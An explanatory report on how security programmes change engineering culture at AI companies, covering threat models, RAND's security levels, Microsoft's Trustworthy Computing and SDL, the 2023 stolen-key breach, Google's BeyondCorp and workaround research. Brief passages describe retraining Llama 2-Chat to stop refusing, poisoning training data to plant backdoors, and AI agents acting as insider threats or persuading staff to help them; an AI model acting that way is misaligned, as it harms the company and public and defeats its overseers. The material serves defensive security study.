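# How security functions change engineering culture in AI development teams

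## What is a security function, and what does it protect at an AI company?

A security function is the group of people in a company whose job is to protect its systems, data and models from theft, tampering and misuse. They run a security programme, which is the set of rules, tools, reviews and training that other staff meet in their daily work. Each measure in the programme, such as an access rule or a required review, is called a control. Most large companies have a security function, but at a company that builds advanced AI it also protects an unusual asset, the model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

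Security staff usually begin with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. They then choose controls to counter those threats. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as needed. Two-party control requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, and compartmentalisation restricts knowledge of a project to people cleared for it.

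When a control gets in an engineer's way, the engineer may ask for an exception, which is permission to break a security rule, usually for a limited time. A manager may sign a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to live with a known risk. Or the engineer may, without asking anyone, find a workaround, which is an unapproved way of getting the work done.

### Security and good behaviour

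AI companies also employ researchers who train models to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests. That training shapes how a model responds to whoever is using it, while the security function controls who can access the model and what the model can access.

Good training cannot replace security, because a thief who has a model's weights can train the good behaviour out. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team and later became director of the research group Palisade, described an example in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. His group spent a couple of hundred dollars retraining Llama 2-Chat, a model to which Meta had given a great deal of safety training. They used a model whose safeguards someone had already broken to write answers to forbidden questions, then trained Llama on those answers. Llama still followed instructions but largely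 stopped refusing.

The two jobs overlap. Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2022 that she considered it a security problem if a model revealed social security numbers or passwords. She also worried about the code that models write. Developers often ran it in poorly isolated test environments, and she did not want a new model running arbitrary code with network access.

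### What there is to steal or spoil

Weights get the most attention because training a model costs far more than running it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) for running a finished model. Someone who steals the weights skips collecting the data, doing the research and nearly all of the computing. The defender's one advantage is that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, so monitoring can detect a copy leaving the company.

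Training code is much smaller than model weights. Ladish thinks it is also harder to protect, because many engineers must read and edit it, and plausibly more important, because a thief could use it to build a stronger model than the one the owners chose to stop at. The thief would still need to obtain the chips to train that model.

Research ideas are the easiest assets to leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, draws on consultations with 20 experts about how to protect them. Some of the most valuable ideas are very compact. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A stolen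 idea can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. However, the idea is worth little to someone without chips and engineers.

Customer data needs protection because people type private things into chatbots. OpenAI once had a fault that let users see the titles of other people's chats. This was embarrassing, but Ladish thought it did not hurt the company's revenue.

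A security function also protects the integrity of training, which an attacker can ruin without stealing anything. According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide *AI security*, someone who slips doctored examples into the training data can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour) or a lasting loyalty to the attacker's aims. Companies increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that one security failure could carry over into later generations.

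### Who might attack

Criminals want something to sell or hold to ransom. Competitors are a less certain threat. DasSarma listed corporate espionage among her concerns, but she and her interviewer agreed that a respectable American company was unlikely to steal a rival's model and run it; buying the service or hiring the staff is easier. States have the most money and patience, and may want a model for military or intelligence use.

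Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage. RAND's experts disagreed on much else but generally agreed that insiders are a serious threat. Insiders include contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes a reported breach that April in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The article also describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology.

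AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, are the newest addition to the threat model. An agent inside the company may have wider access than any single employee, as 80,000 Hours points out, and it can act faster than people can step in. If its goals differ from the company's, it becomes a new kind of insider threat. Ladish also worried that a sufficiently persuasive AI might talk several employees into helping it, which a human spy can seldom do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, even without bad intent, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show an engineer material from a project the engineer has no clearance to see.

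### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that describe what it would take to stop each class. Much of the field now uses these levels as shorthand.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Scale of one attack | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Least privilege for staff accounts |
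| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and better access | Two-party control over sensitive uses of the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | An egress limit built into the hardware |
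| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights outside live use sit on a network with no outside connection |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND offered the lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and companies have their own schemes, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 controls.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about egress limits, which some considered an excellent defence with few drawbacks and others considered useless and harmful to legitimate work. The most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to do the most harm to a company's productivity,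 collaboration and culture.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements, followed in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. If this outside estimate is right, they can expect to stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state.

### What engineering culture is, and how to measure it

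Engineering culture is the shared habits, incentives and expectations that shape how a technical team works when nobody is checking. This makes it awkward to study, because a researcher observing the team is also checking on it.

Researchers can use surveys to ask many engineers the same questions, such as whether they would report their own security mistake, and compare the answers between teams or over time. However, people tend to give answers that flatter them. Interviews are better at uncovering reasons, but the samples are small. An observer who sits with a team for weeks can see habits that its members have stopped noticing, though a company with secrets has good reason to keep observers out. Records of behaviour include how soon people install updates, how many exceptions they request, and how many copies of a file are on the network. These records show what people did without relying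 on their own accounts, but someone still has to find out why they did it.

AI companies must already hold many such records. RAND's list for SL2 alone includes logs of every sensitive interaction with the weights, monitoring of copies of the weights, and drills to find employees who ignore the rules. But the results belong to the companies, so outsiders mostly have to rely on interviews, often with people much more senior than the engineers in question. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies, and all 14 were senior staff. Their views on how a control would affect the culture are informed opinions rather than measurements.

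### Four routes from security to culture

Security can change how a team works through rules, tools, incentives and shared habits. RAND's lists contain examples of each.

Rules limit what people may do. Strict remote-work policies appear at SL2, and at SL3 a researcher needs someone else's approval for certain uses of the weights. A company can introduce a rule overnight, but people may not follow it when they're busy.

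Security tools change what people can do. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, companies enforce their policies through code instead of relying on staff to comply, and they give researchers access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Researchers can still run their experiments but can't easily take the file away. This limits most work very little, because most uses of the weights never required free access to the whole file.

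When a security control conflicts with a deadline, incentives determine which takes priority. At SL4, the security team can refuse compromises that other departments want, and preventing leaks comes ahead of other company goals. Market pressure works against this priority. Ladish observed that a startup is far more likely to fail for lack of customers than because of a break-in, so it is rational for most startups to put security second. He thought AI companies were in a similar position, and that even OpenAI would survive the theft of its weights and had stronger reasons to ship the next model than to prevent the loss. The wider public would bear much of the harm from such a theft.

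Shared habits are what colleagues expect of one another, such as locking a screen or keeping quiet about work at a party. To change them, the security function has to persuade people who think differently. 80,000 Hours contrasts the "security mindset", a trained attention to how a system could fail, with the builder's mindset of many researchers and founders, who look for what could go right. Habits are probably the slowest thing to change, but they address threats that nothing else does. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put human leaks at the top of their list of threats, including careless remarks in conversation and at conferences, which no software can filter.

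The routes affect each other. A tool that makes the safe way of working easier may turn it into a habit, while a rule will be hard to enforce if the people who ignore it get promoted. Any of the routes can cause spillover, an effect of security work on something outside its purpose, such as reliability or privacy.

### How AI researchers worked before strict security

AI companies took many of their research customs from universities and much of their pace from startups. The customs that matter most for security are publishing openly, sharing access widely and installing other people's software without much thought. All three helped research move quickly, but each also gives attackers a way in.

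Researchers published their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and often released code and models as well. This is a problem for a security function because publication is irreversible. In early 2023 Meta gave outside researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model on request. Within a couple of weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download, which Ladish considered predictable once thousands of people had access. Openness had begun to shrink well before then, when OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and let customers use the model through an online service. Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* reported that by 2024 Google DeepMind had reconsidered how it publishes and shares its work for fear of Chinese exploitation.

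Research teams had wide access because it was convenient. They share a cluster, a large pool of linked computers, and work faster if anyone can open a colleague's files, restart a stalled job or pick up a checkpoint, the saved state of a partly trained model. But an attacker who takes over one account can then open everything that account can. Old checkpoints add to the risk because each is another copy to guard. DasSarma advised encrypting them and moving them to slow offline storage, with an alarm on any attempt to retrieve them.

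Work also spread beyond the cluster. The Washington Times (2024) reported claims by the consultancy Gladstone AI that people had run experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision, and that researchers worked from coffee shops. Some of Gladstone's material was second-hand, including one conversation that an insider relayed. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, and expected the practice to fade. A company that allowed this would fail SL2, let alone SL3, so either the practice has since ended or the industry-wide estimate of SL3 is too high.

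AI research depends on outside packages, which are ready-made software that a programmer can install with one command. A package usually runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so a malicious one can read whatever that researcher can read. Packages also often bring in other packages that nobody on the team has looked at. DasSarma gave the example of a JavaScript package, built into many other projects, whose author released an update that wiped the disks of computers in Russia and Belarus. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs. Remedies such as freezing versions and auditing each package before use take away the speed that made outside packages attractive. In the sealed government facilities DasSarma described, an extreme case, developers need a local copy of every package repository and manual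 they would normally look up online.

Critics doubted that AI companies would give these habits up. In *lock down the labs*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that the companies measured their security against "random tech startups". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Gladstone AI, went further and said they were unable, "for cultural and economic reasons", to adopt the security culture the technology requires. Both were arguing for drastic action, and "unable" is a strong word for companies that had already stopped publishing much of their work. In 2022, DasSarma had taken a less gloomy and perhaps more realistic view. She expected academics to keep their culture of sharing, but thought the field would change anyway, "by replacement rather than convincing people", as the leading work moved into the few companies that could afford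 the computers.

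## What happened when software companies built security into development?

Software companies went through a similar change about twenty years before AI companies did. Their engineers also earned credit for shipping features quickly, and security staff usually came in late, to patch flaws that attackers had already found. Microsoft is the best-documented case because its leaders ordered the change openly and its engineers published the method and the results, so most of the evidence comes from Microsoft itself. The main exception is a 2024 US government review, which found that the company had drifted away from its promises.

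### Gates's memo and the halt to Windows

Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through Microsoft's server software in 2001. That December, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Universal Plug and Play, a Windows XP feature for finding devices on a network. Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) traced the company's response to senior executive Jim Allchin's reaction to that flaw. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) gives more credit to another executive, Craig Mundie, who wanted the company to concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices, and who won over Bill Gates, its founder and chairman.

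On 15 January 2002 Gates emailed every full-time employee to say that "Trustworthy Computing" was now Microsoft's highest priority. Whenever a new feature competed with fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". He justified this on commercial grounds, arguing that customers would not use clever features in software they didn't trust. He also asked for reliability and privacy, with software as dependable as electricity and users in control of their own data.

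Outsiders were unimpressed. The Register printed the whole memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and mocked Gates for citing a change to the Outlook email program as a good example, since Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack pointed out that progress towards trustworthiness is much harder to judge than progress towards a list of features.

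Microsoft acted quickly. Steve Lipner, who ran much of the security work, told CODE Magazine that about four people trained everyone who contributed to Windows, 8,500 people in all, in the last week of January, filling a 950-seat room ten times. Developers, testers and program managers had separate courses. On 1 February they all stopped their normal work. They wrote threat models first, then reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for parts they could close off to outsiders.

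Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (2002) reported that Microsoft had planned a one-month halt. Thurrott reported that it lasted 10 to 12 weeks and delayed updates to Windows XP and Windows 2000. If all 8,500 people stopped for that long, the halt used 1,600 to 2,000 person-years of work. Redmond Channel Partner's *Viewpoint* (2003) reported that Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, put the investment at $200 million. OpenAI similarly paused training in 2026.

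### What the Security Development Lifecycle asked of engineers

Microsoft could not stop work for three months every time it made a product, so it spread the same tasks over the whole project and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL. Senior leaders approved the SDL in 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner and Howard (2005) described how it worked in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. It was required for any software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was meant for use in an organisation. Games for very young children were exempt. Howard said in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that the SDL was "absolutely mandatory" and that the order came from Gates and Ballmer.

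Security work began in the requirements phase, before anyone had written code. The product team had to ask the central security team for an adviser, or "security buddy", who stayed with the project until release. Engineers wrote their security goals into the planning documents, and the adviser told them which standards they would have to meet later. This early notice was partly to protect the schedule, because a surprise requirement in the last month can delay the product.

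In the design phase, engineers had to list every part of the program that an outsider could reach, called its attack surface, and question anything that made it larger. They were expected to switch off features that most customers wouldn't use. Each component also needed its own threat model, in which engineers estimated the risk of each attack and chose a countermeasure.

In threat modelling, engineers might consider a component that opens files sent by email. A stranger controls what is in the file, and a malformed one might overrun the memory set aside for it. The engineers might therefore give that code as few privileges as possible and test it harder than the rest. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), although its benefits are hard to count because it prevents some bugs from being written.

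In the implementation phase, developers now had to use safer ways of handling text and memory, run Microsoft's own code scanners, and have trained colleagues review the code for security flaws. Testers still confirmed that features worked, but they also had to use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks.

The verification phase began once outside users were trying the product. The team then held a "security push", a smaller version of the 2002 halt. Engineers reviewed code from earlier versions as well as their new work. Lipner and Howard admitted that the timing was accidental, because the products happened to be at this stage when Gates sent his memo, but they came to think it was a good time for the push.

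The central team carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before a product was finished. Engineers filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. The reviewers reopened bugs that the product team had dismissed as harmless, checked the product against new flaws in similar software and, for major releases, tried to break in. They told top management how well the product was likely to stand up to attack, rather than simply passing or failing it. If they found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to go back to the stage where it should have caught them.

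Security work continued after release. When an outsider reported a flaw, engineers had to look for the cause as well as ship a patch, and the security team might then improve a scanner or order a review of related code. Engineers also took security training every year, typically for half a day.

All this relied on about a dozen specialists, who worked with some 20,000 engineers, according to Network World. Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would remain responsible for their own security. When some teams complained that the SDL was too centred on Windows, the company kept a single process but let the requirements vary by product.

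### Did the software become safer?

Howard published the early results on a Microsoft blog in 2004. He counted security bulletins, the public notices that Microsoft issued with its patches.

| Product | Periods compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days after each release | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
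| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important. These products went through only parts of the SDL, because Microsoft had not yet turned it into a full process.

The drops are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the numbers are small. If each of the eight Exchange bulletins had been equally likely to come before or after the service pack, the probability of one or none coming after it would be about 3.5%. The equivalent probability for SQL Server is about 1%. It is harder to work out what else changed.

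Microsoft counted the security bulletins itself, and for Windows it also assigned some of the severity ratings used in the count. The "important" rating did not exist when Windows 2000 came out, so staff re-rated the old bulletins. When critics objected, Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that they had applied the same rules to both products. He wrote that Microsoft had used three ratings in the Windows 2000 era, but he and Lipner later wrote that it had no formal rating system when the product was released. In either case, people with an interest in the result rated the older product's bulletins in hindsight.

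Bulletin counts can also understate the number of flaws, because one bulletin can cover many. In October 2003, during the period Howard was counting for Windows Server 2003, Microsoft began to release most patches once a month, which made it easier to bundle them. One bulletin in April 2004, MS04-011, covered fourteen flaws. Microsoft later became warier of bulletin counts. Its *Q&A* (2010) promoted a press interview with Lipner, headlined with advice not to judge the company's security by the number of bulletins.

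In that interview Lipner attributed the improvement to safer code and a smaller attack surface. The distinction matters for culture because shipping a feature switched off means a flaw in it will threaten fewer customers, even if the engineers make as many mistakes as before. In its first two years the new version of Microsoft's web server had only one bulletin, for a component that was off by default. Customers were safer either way, but the number of bulletins doesn't measure how much better the engineers had become at writing code.

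Another weakness of the SQL Server and Exchange comparisons is that the counts might have fallen anyway. By the time the service packs arrived, outsiders had been looking for flaws in both products for roughly two years and had probably found many of the easy ones. But more people were probably looking for flaws in Microsoft's software by 2003 than in 2000, which would have pushed the later counts up.

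Lipner and Howard had a better test for Windows XP Service Pack 2. They checked whether flaws that outsiders had reported in earlier versions still affected the new one. Security changes that Microsoft had already planned but not yet discussed publicly blocked a significant number of them. Microsoft ran this test too, but the result did not depend on how many flaws people happened to find in a given year.

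Microsoft's paper on the SDL said it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, then concluded a few pages later that the SDL was effective. The caution was better founded than the conclusion, because although the products very likely did become safer, nobody outside the company measured by how much. Customers also had to wait for the benefit, since most were still running older software. Microsoft issued a record 60 security bulletins in 2001 and another 48 by mid-September 2002.

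In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard warned that the number of vulnerabilities would never reach zero and the work would never end. The problems that followed fit his warning fairly well.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and its main cloud competitors.

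The hackers had a signing key, the secret key a cloud service uses to sign the token it issues when someone logs in. The token proves who the person is, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and skip the login. Companies therefore replace, or rotate, their keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working.

Microsoft created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff rotated consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped the rotations altogether after one contributed to a major cloud outage that year. It had automated rotation for business accounts but had not finished doing so for consumer accounts. It also had no alert to warn the responsible team that a key was getting old.

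A consumer key still should not have worked on government email. But customers had asked for a single place that listed the keys for both systems, and when Microsoft provided one, it did not properly update its software to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, the Exchange email service for organisations began accepting tokens signed with consumer keys. With the old key, the hackers could use this flaw to get into almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

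State Department staff discovered the break-in, using a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the review ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the key had been stolen.

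The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It quoted Gates's memo and found that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also noted that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked, and that a different group, linked to Russian intelligence, got into Microsoft's corporate email only months later.

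The Board based its judgement about Microsoft's culture mainly on management decisions. It did not publish a study of how ordinary engineers worked, so the report is better evidence of what Microsoft's leaders put first than of what its developers did day to day. Two breaches are also too few to show whether the company's code had become worse since the 2000s.

"Drift" may not be quite the right word, either. Microsoft built the SDL for products that it finished, reviewed and shipped. The consumer login system was older than the SDL, and keeping it safe meant repeating a tedious job on a service that had to keep running. Even a team that wrote excellent code could have failed at this. Two of Gates's goals also conflicted in the 2021 decision. Faced with an outage, Microsoft protected reliability at the expense of security.

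### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported, and expanded it in May 2024. Chief executive Satya Nadella repeated Gates's order in a memo to all staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told staff who had to choose between security and another priority to "Do security", even if this delayed a new feature or ended support for an old system.

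The larger change was to incentives. Microsoft's *Security above all else* announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. Deputy security chiefs would work alongside engineering teams. Top executives would review progress weekly, and the board would review it quarterly. According to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*, by April 2025 every employee also had a security priority that counted in performance reviews.

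Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reported Microsoft's estimate that its new security initiative had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months. This is about 31,000 years of work, more than fifteen times as much as the Windows halt took. The comparison is rough because the new initiative covers the whole company and Microsoft has not explained how it made the estimate.

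The most detailed progress figures are for phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses a physical key or similar proof that a fake login page can't capture. In April 2025, 92% of Microsoft employee accounts had it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported 99.6% of employees and devices that November, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported 99.97% of "user/device pairs" the following July. Microsoft counted something different each time, so the figures don't form an exact trend, but coverage is now close to complete.

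By July 2026 Microsoft had also removed 1.4 million unused apps, up from 730,000 in May 2024, and closed public access to more than 732,000 resources. More than 99% of full-time employees had completed the compulsory training. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve with significant progress. If the initiative still has the 28 objectives it had in April 2025, the other ten are in none of these groups.

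These figures all measure how widely Microsoft has applied its controls. Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one forgotten app or old account. But the figures don't show whether break-ins have become rarer, or whether engineers under deadline pressure now make different choices. This gap is more important because Microsoft ties pay to milestones, which gives managers a reason to concentrate on whatever the company counts.

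### Google and BeyondCorp

In January 2010, Google disclosed that hackers in China had stolen intellectual property and got into targeted Gmail accounts. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies. Google's investigators later linked the group behind it to the hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. In 2009 the group was already looking for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept their keys.

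Like most companies, Google had relied on a protected office network. The company trusted people because they were on that network, so someone in the building or connected from home could reach many internal systems. A hacker who took over one employee's laptop could also reach many systems, as with the shared clusters at AI companies.

Google replaced this arrangement with a system called BeyondCorp, which gives no one access just for being on the office network. When an engineer opens an internal tool, the request goes to a gateway that checks who the person is, whether the company manages the device and whether the device's software is up to date. The gateway then applies the rules for that tool. A laptop that has missed its updates might still open the lunch menu but not the source code. The same checks apply in the office and in a café. This approach is now widely known as zero trust.

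Engineers lost the broad access that came with being inside the building. In return, they could work from anywhere without first connecting to a VPN. Google moved people over gradually. It tested the new rules against employees' real network traffic to see what would break, and fixed the tools that needed the old network before removing it. This probably did much to prevent workarounds, because people had fewer reasons to look for them.

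The Cyber Safety Review Board also learned of changes to Google's login systems. Google began recording many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, so that it could recognise forgeries. It also automated key rotation where possible and gave staff physical security keys. Recording tokens and rotating keys automatically would both have helped against the 2023 attack on Microsoft. However, the Board's account of these changes came from Google, which competes with Microsoft for cloud customers. The Board's findings support the claim that Google fixed the right things, but they don't measure how well Google has maintained its culture since.

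### From a final gate to automated checks

Microsoft's Final Security Review took place months before a product shipped. This was reasonable when a new version of Windows came out every few years, but an online service may change many times a day. During the 2010s many companies combined development and operations into a single job, called DevOps, in which the engineers who write a service also help run it. DevSecOps added security to this job.

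The main tool is the pipeline, an automated sequence that builds, tests and installs each change to the code. In DevSecOps the pipeline also runs security checks, which can look for risky code, passwords left in files, outside packages with known flaws, and servers with unsafe settings. Engineers get the results within minutes, while they still remember what they wrote, instead of months later.

Many of the checks are not new. Lipner and Howard required code scanning and fuzzing in 2005, and they considered last-minute attack testing a poor way to find bugs. They argued that if testers found many flaws at the end, the earlier stages had failed. DevSecOps takes this argument further by repeating the early checks for every change.

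It also lets automated checks block changes. Unlike a reviewer, a check can't consider an engineer's reasons and only applies its settings. If it raises too many false alarms, engineers will learn to dismiss its warnings, and if it never blocks anything, a busy team can ignore it. A company that adopts DevSecOps therefore still needs security staff to choose and adjust the settings and deal with exceptions.

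Microsoft now does much of this. According to its July 2026 figures, 83% of its pipelines cannot fetch packages from unapproved sources. Such a rule would directly affect AI researchers' habit of installing whatever package looks useful, so it would help to know which teams the other 17% belong to, but Microsoft has not said. Automated systems also patch about three million flaws a month in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

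AI has also begun to take over some of the reviewing. Microsoft has built a system of several AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, settings, network and login permissions together, looking for small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the problems the system reported, so few of its reports were false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how many problems it missed.

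Examining these parts together is a real improvement on scanning code alone. The 2023 break-in needed both an old key and a flaw in how another system checked it, so a tool that examined only one could easily have missed the danger. But no scanner could have made Microsoft resume rotating its keys, because someone had to decide that doing so was worth the risk of another outage.

### What the successful efforts had in common

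Microsoft and Google are both rich and acted after attackers had embarrassed them. Companies that tried the same things and failed have left much less of a record. Explanations of why these efforts worked are therefore educated guesses, although some have good evidence behind them.

An order from the top probably has the best evidence behind it. Lipner and Howard wrote that the 2002 security pushes would have been much harder without active support from senior management, because they disrupted every team's plans. No security team could have stopped work on Windows for ten weeks on its own authority. The Board evidently agreed, since its first recommendation in 2024 was that Microsoft's chief executive and directors take charge of security culture. But an order can lose its effect over time, as when Microsoft stopped rotating its keys in 2021 even though Gates's memo was still famous.

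Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. Under the SDL, a product could not ship without a review by people outside its team, and one early review significantly changed which features of Windows Server 2003 were on by default. The Board wanted Microsoft to consider holding back new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. A release review protects customers from a flawed product, but thieves can steal an AI model's weights long before release, so AI companies also need someone who can delay a training run or restrict access to it.

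Tools that make the safe way easy matter because security teams are small. A dozen specialists can't watch 20,000 engineers, but they can improve the scanner that everyone uses. In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner (2019) credited much of the SDL's success to a team that helped developers write secure code instead of measuring their compliance, though in 2005 he and Howard had planned to report security metrics to executives and let teams compare their scores. Lipner was describing his own work and may have judged it too favorably. Field studies are a better test of what persuades developers.

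Microsoft now uses the term "paved path" for a recommended way of working that makes the safe option easy. It turns a paved path into a standard once the path clearly improves either engineers' experience or the security, quality or compliance of their work. BeyondCorp similarly made remote work both simpler and safer. Companies have to keep enforcing controls that only add effort.

Upkeep is the condition that gets the least attention, and the one Microsoft failed to meet. People notice new training, reviews and tools, but they don't notice the replacement of an old key unless it causes an outage. The best remedy is to automate the replacement and set an alarm for when the automation fails. Microsoft had automated it for business accounts, but its consumer system had neither the automation nor the alarm, and a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

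## What makes engineers adopt security practices or work around them?

Bill Gates could send every Windows developer to a training session, but afterwards they made most of their security decisions at their own desks, with nobody checking. Researchers have studied how people make such decisions by interviewing them, surveying them and, in two studies, taking jobs alongside them. Most of this research took place at ordinary companies. The studies of people who build machine-learning systems are smaller, and none followed a team at a leading AI company.

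### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposes that employees decide whether to follow a security rule by weighing its drawbacks and benefits for themselves and, as they see it, for the organisation. Security staff tend to assume instead that people who break the rules don't understand them. The proposal draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations. These employees would put up with some effort for the organisation's sake, but only up to a limit, which the researchers called the compliance budget. They argued that managers should look after this budget as carefully as they look after money.

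Suppose an engineer will tolerate about twenty minutes of security work a day. Logging in to systems takes ten minutes, and chasing approvals takes eight. A new rule that takes five minutes is reasonable by itself, but it pushes the total past the limit, and the engineer may then start to neglect any of the three. A security team that judges each control separately will miss this. The team can reduce the total by making a control quicker, or raise the limit by convincing engineers that the control matters.

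The idea of a compliance budget is closer to a metaphor than a measurement. Seventeen interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is, and the reasoning can become circular, because any failure to comply can be explained by saying the budget ran out. A proper test would add an unrelated burden, such as a longer login, and see whether people followed an unchanged rule less consistently.

### Shadow security

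In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational, each lasting about 50 minutes. Many of those who broke security rules were still trying to be careful. When the official method was too slow or impossible, they devised their own protections. Kirlappos and colleagues called these shadow security because security staff and senior managers seldom saw them.

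| What employees described | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Took active steps to protect sensitive information | 108 |
| Found that security blocked their main task | 53 |
| Found that following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| Used unapproved methods when security blocked them | 43 |
| Devised their own solutions because IT support or access was slow | 38 |
| Wrote passwords down | 37 |
| Used a colleague's account | 13 |
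| Kept files on a laptop because the remote connection was slow | 12 |

One employee, who had no encrypted memory stick, moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, but deleting a file usually leaves the data on the stick until something overwrites it. Another described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the team's systems, used other people's logins in the meantime, and got access when about to leave. Borrowed logins let people get their work done, but nobody can tell from the access records who opened what.

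Employees learned much of what they knew about security from their own team. Fifty-seven said they picked it up by talking with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said that managers decided who could see which data. Yet the three managers who took part had received no security training, so each team could end up with its own version of the rules. Team habits sometimes helped. One employee got used to locking the screen because a colleague would turn the display upside down for anyone who forgot.

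Kirlappos and colleagues advise companies to study workarounds before trying to eliminate them, since each one shows where a control doesn't fit the work. They also warn that widespread rule-breaking makes attacks harder to spot. If dozens of people share accounts and copy files to laptops every day, a thief who does the same will not stand out.

The participants had volunteered in reply to a company newsletter, and the interviewers asked about policies without pressing anyone to admit breaking them. There were therefore probably more workarounds than the table lists. Many participants worked in departments such as customer service, finance and marketing, so the study is better evidence of why employees avoid controls than of how engineers write code.

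### What happened after a security audit

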